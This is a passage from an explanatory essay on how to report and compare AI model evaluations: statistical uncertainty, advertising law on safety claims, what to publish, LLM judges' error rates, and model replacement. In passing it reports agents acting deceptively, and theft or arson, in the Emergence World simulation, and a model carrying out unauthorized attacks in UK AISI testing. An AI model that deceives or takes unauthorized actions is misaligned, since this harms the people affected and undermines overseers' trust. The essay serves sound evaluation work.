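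The UK AI Security Institute has contributed tools and examples for careful evaluation, including the HiBayES software described earlier. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which British, Australian and EU evaluators gave two open models a set of cybersecurity tasks, sampled each task ten times and used HiBayES to estimate the uncertainty. They called the models E and F so that the results couldn't be used to rank named products. Such care isn't yet standard, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that researchers frequently compare agents without any statistical test.

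US advertising law applies when a company uses a comparison to sell something. The Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" needs at least the level of proof it claims to have. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one and the cost of gathering the evidence, much as in the calculation above. Competitors can also sue over false or misleading advertising under the federal Lanham Act. These rules don't cover an ordinary news headline, but a developer that put "Claude was the safest" in an advertisement would probably need evidence for it.

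### What a report should publish

A reader can judge a comparison between models only if the researchers publish enough to show how they reached it.

| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | Readers can't see the spread, and researchers can drop awkward results |
| The rule for choosing a "representative" run | The most dramatic run may stand in for the typical one |
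| Model versions, settings and the dates of the runs | Nobody can tell which product the result describes |
| The comparisons and measures planned in advance | The largest of many chance differences can become the headline |
| Intervals for gaps and ranks | A narrow lead looks the same as a wide one |
| Prompts, definitions and full logs | Outsiders can't recount the events or look for other harms |

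Emergence AI has published much of this, but not the results of its other runs. A table of each run's model, date, survivors and crimes would fit on a page.

Full logs are useful because they can show important failures that final scores don't. When the Princeton researchers examined transcripts from a customer-service test, the most common violation they found was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown.

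If a language model does the counting, the report should also name the model and give its error rate. In the Emergence World study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 28 actions in the mixed town as deceptive, but only 12 of those flags were correct. Some of the others were truthful reports of theft or arson that it had labelled as fabricated. It also judged the town run by Gemini 3 Flash, a model from its own family, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible weakness. The international network recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

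### When a model is replaced

A result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 still applies to that model, but it stops being a good reason to choose "Claude" once the company sells a different model under that name. The new model may have been trained differently, and newer models aren't always safer. UK AISI found more unauthorized attacks from GPT-6 Astra than from its predecessors. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

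A comparison of two models is out of date once either one changes, so a ranking of several models goes out of date faster than a result for one. If each of four ranked models lasts six months on average and replacements come at random, the first replacement will come after about six weeks on average. One of the models in a simulation with 15-day runs could be replaced before the researchers finish writing the paper.

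Evaluators can still use old results as a prior for the new model, giving them less weight to account for the changes. A few new runs will show whether they reduced the weight enough. Akkil and colleagues say they will document the closest available successor when a provider retires a model they used. That helps anyone repeating the study, but the successor needs its own runs before it can replace its predecessor in the table. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, so evaluators need to date even a current version's results and repeat the runs occasionally.
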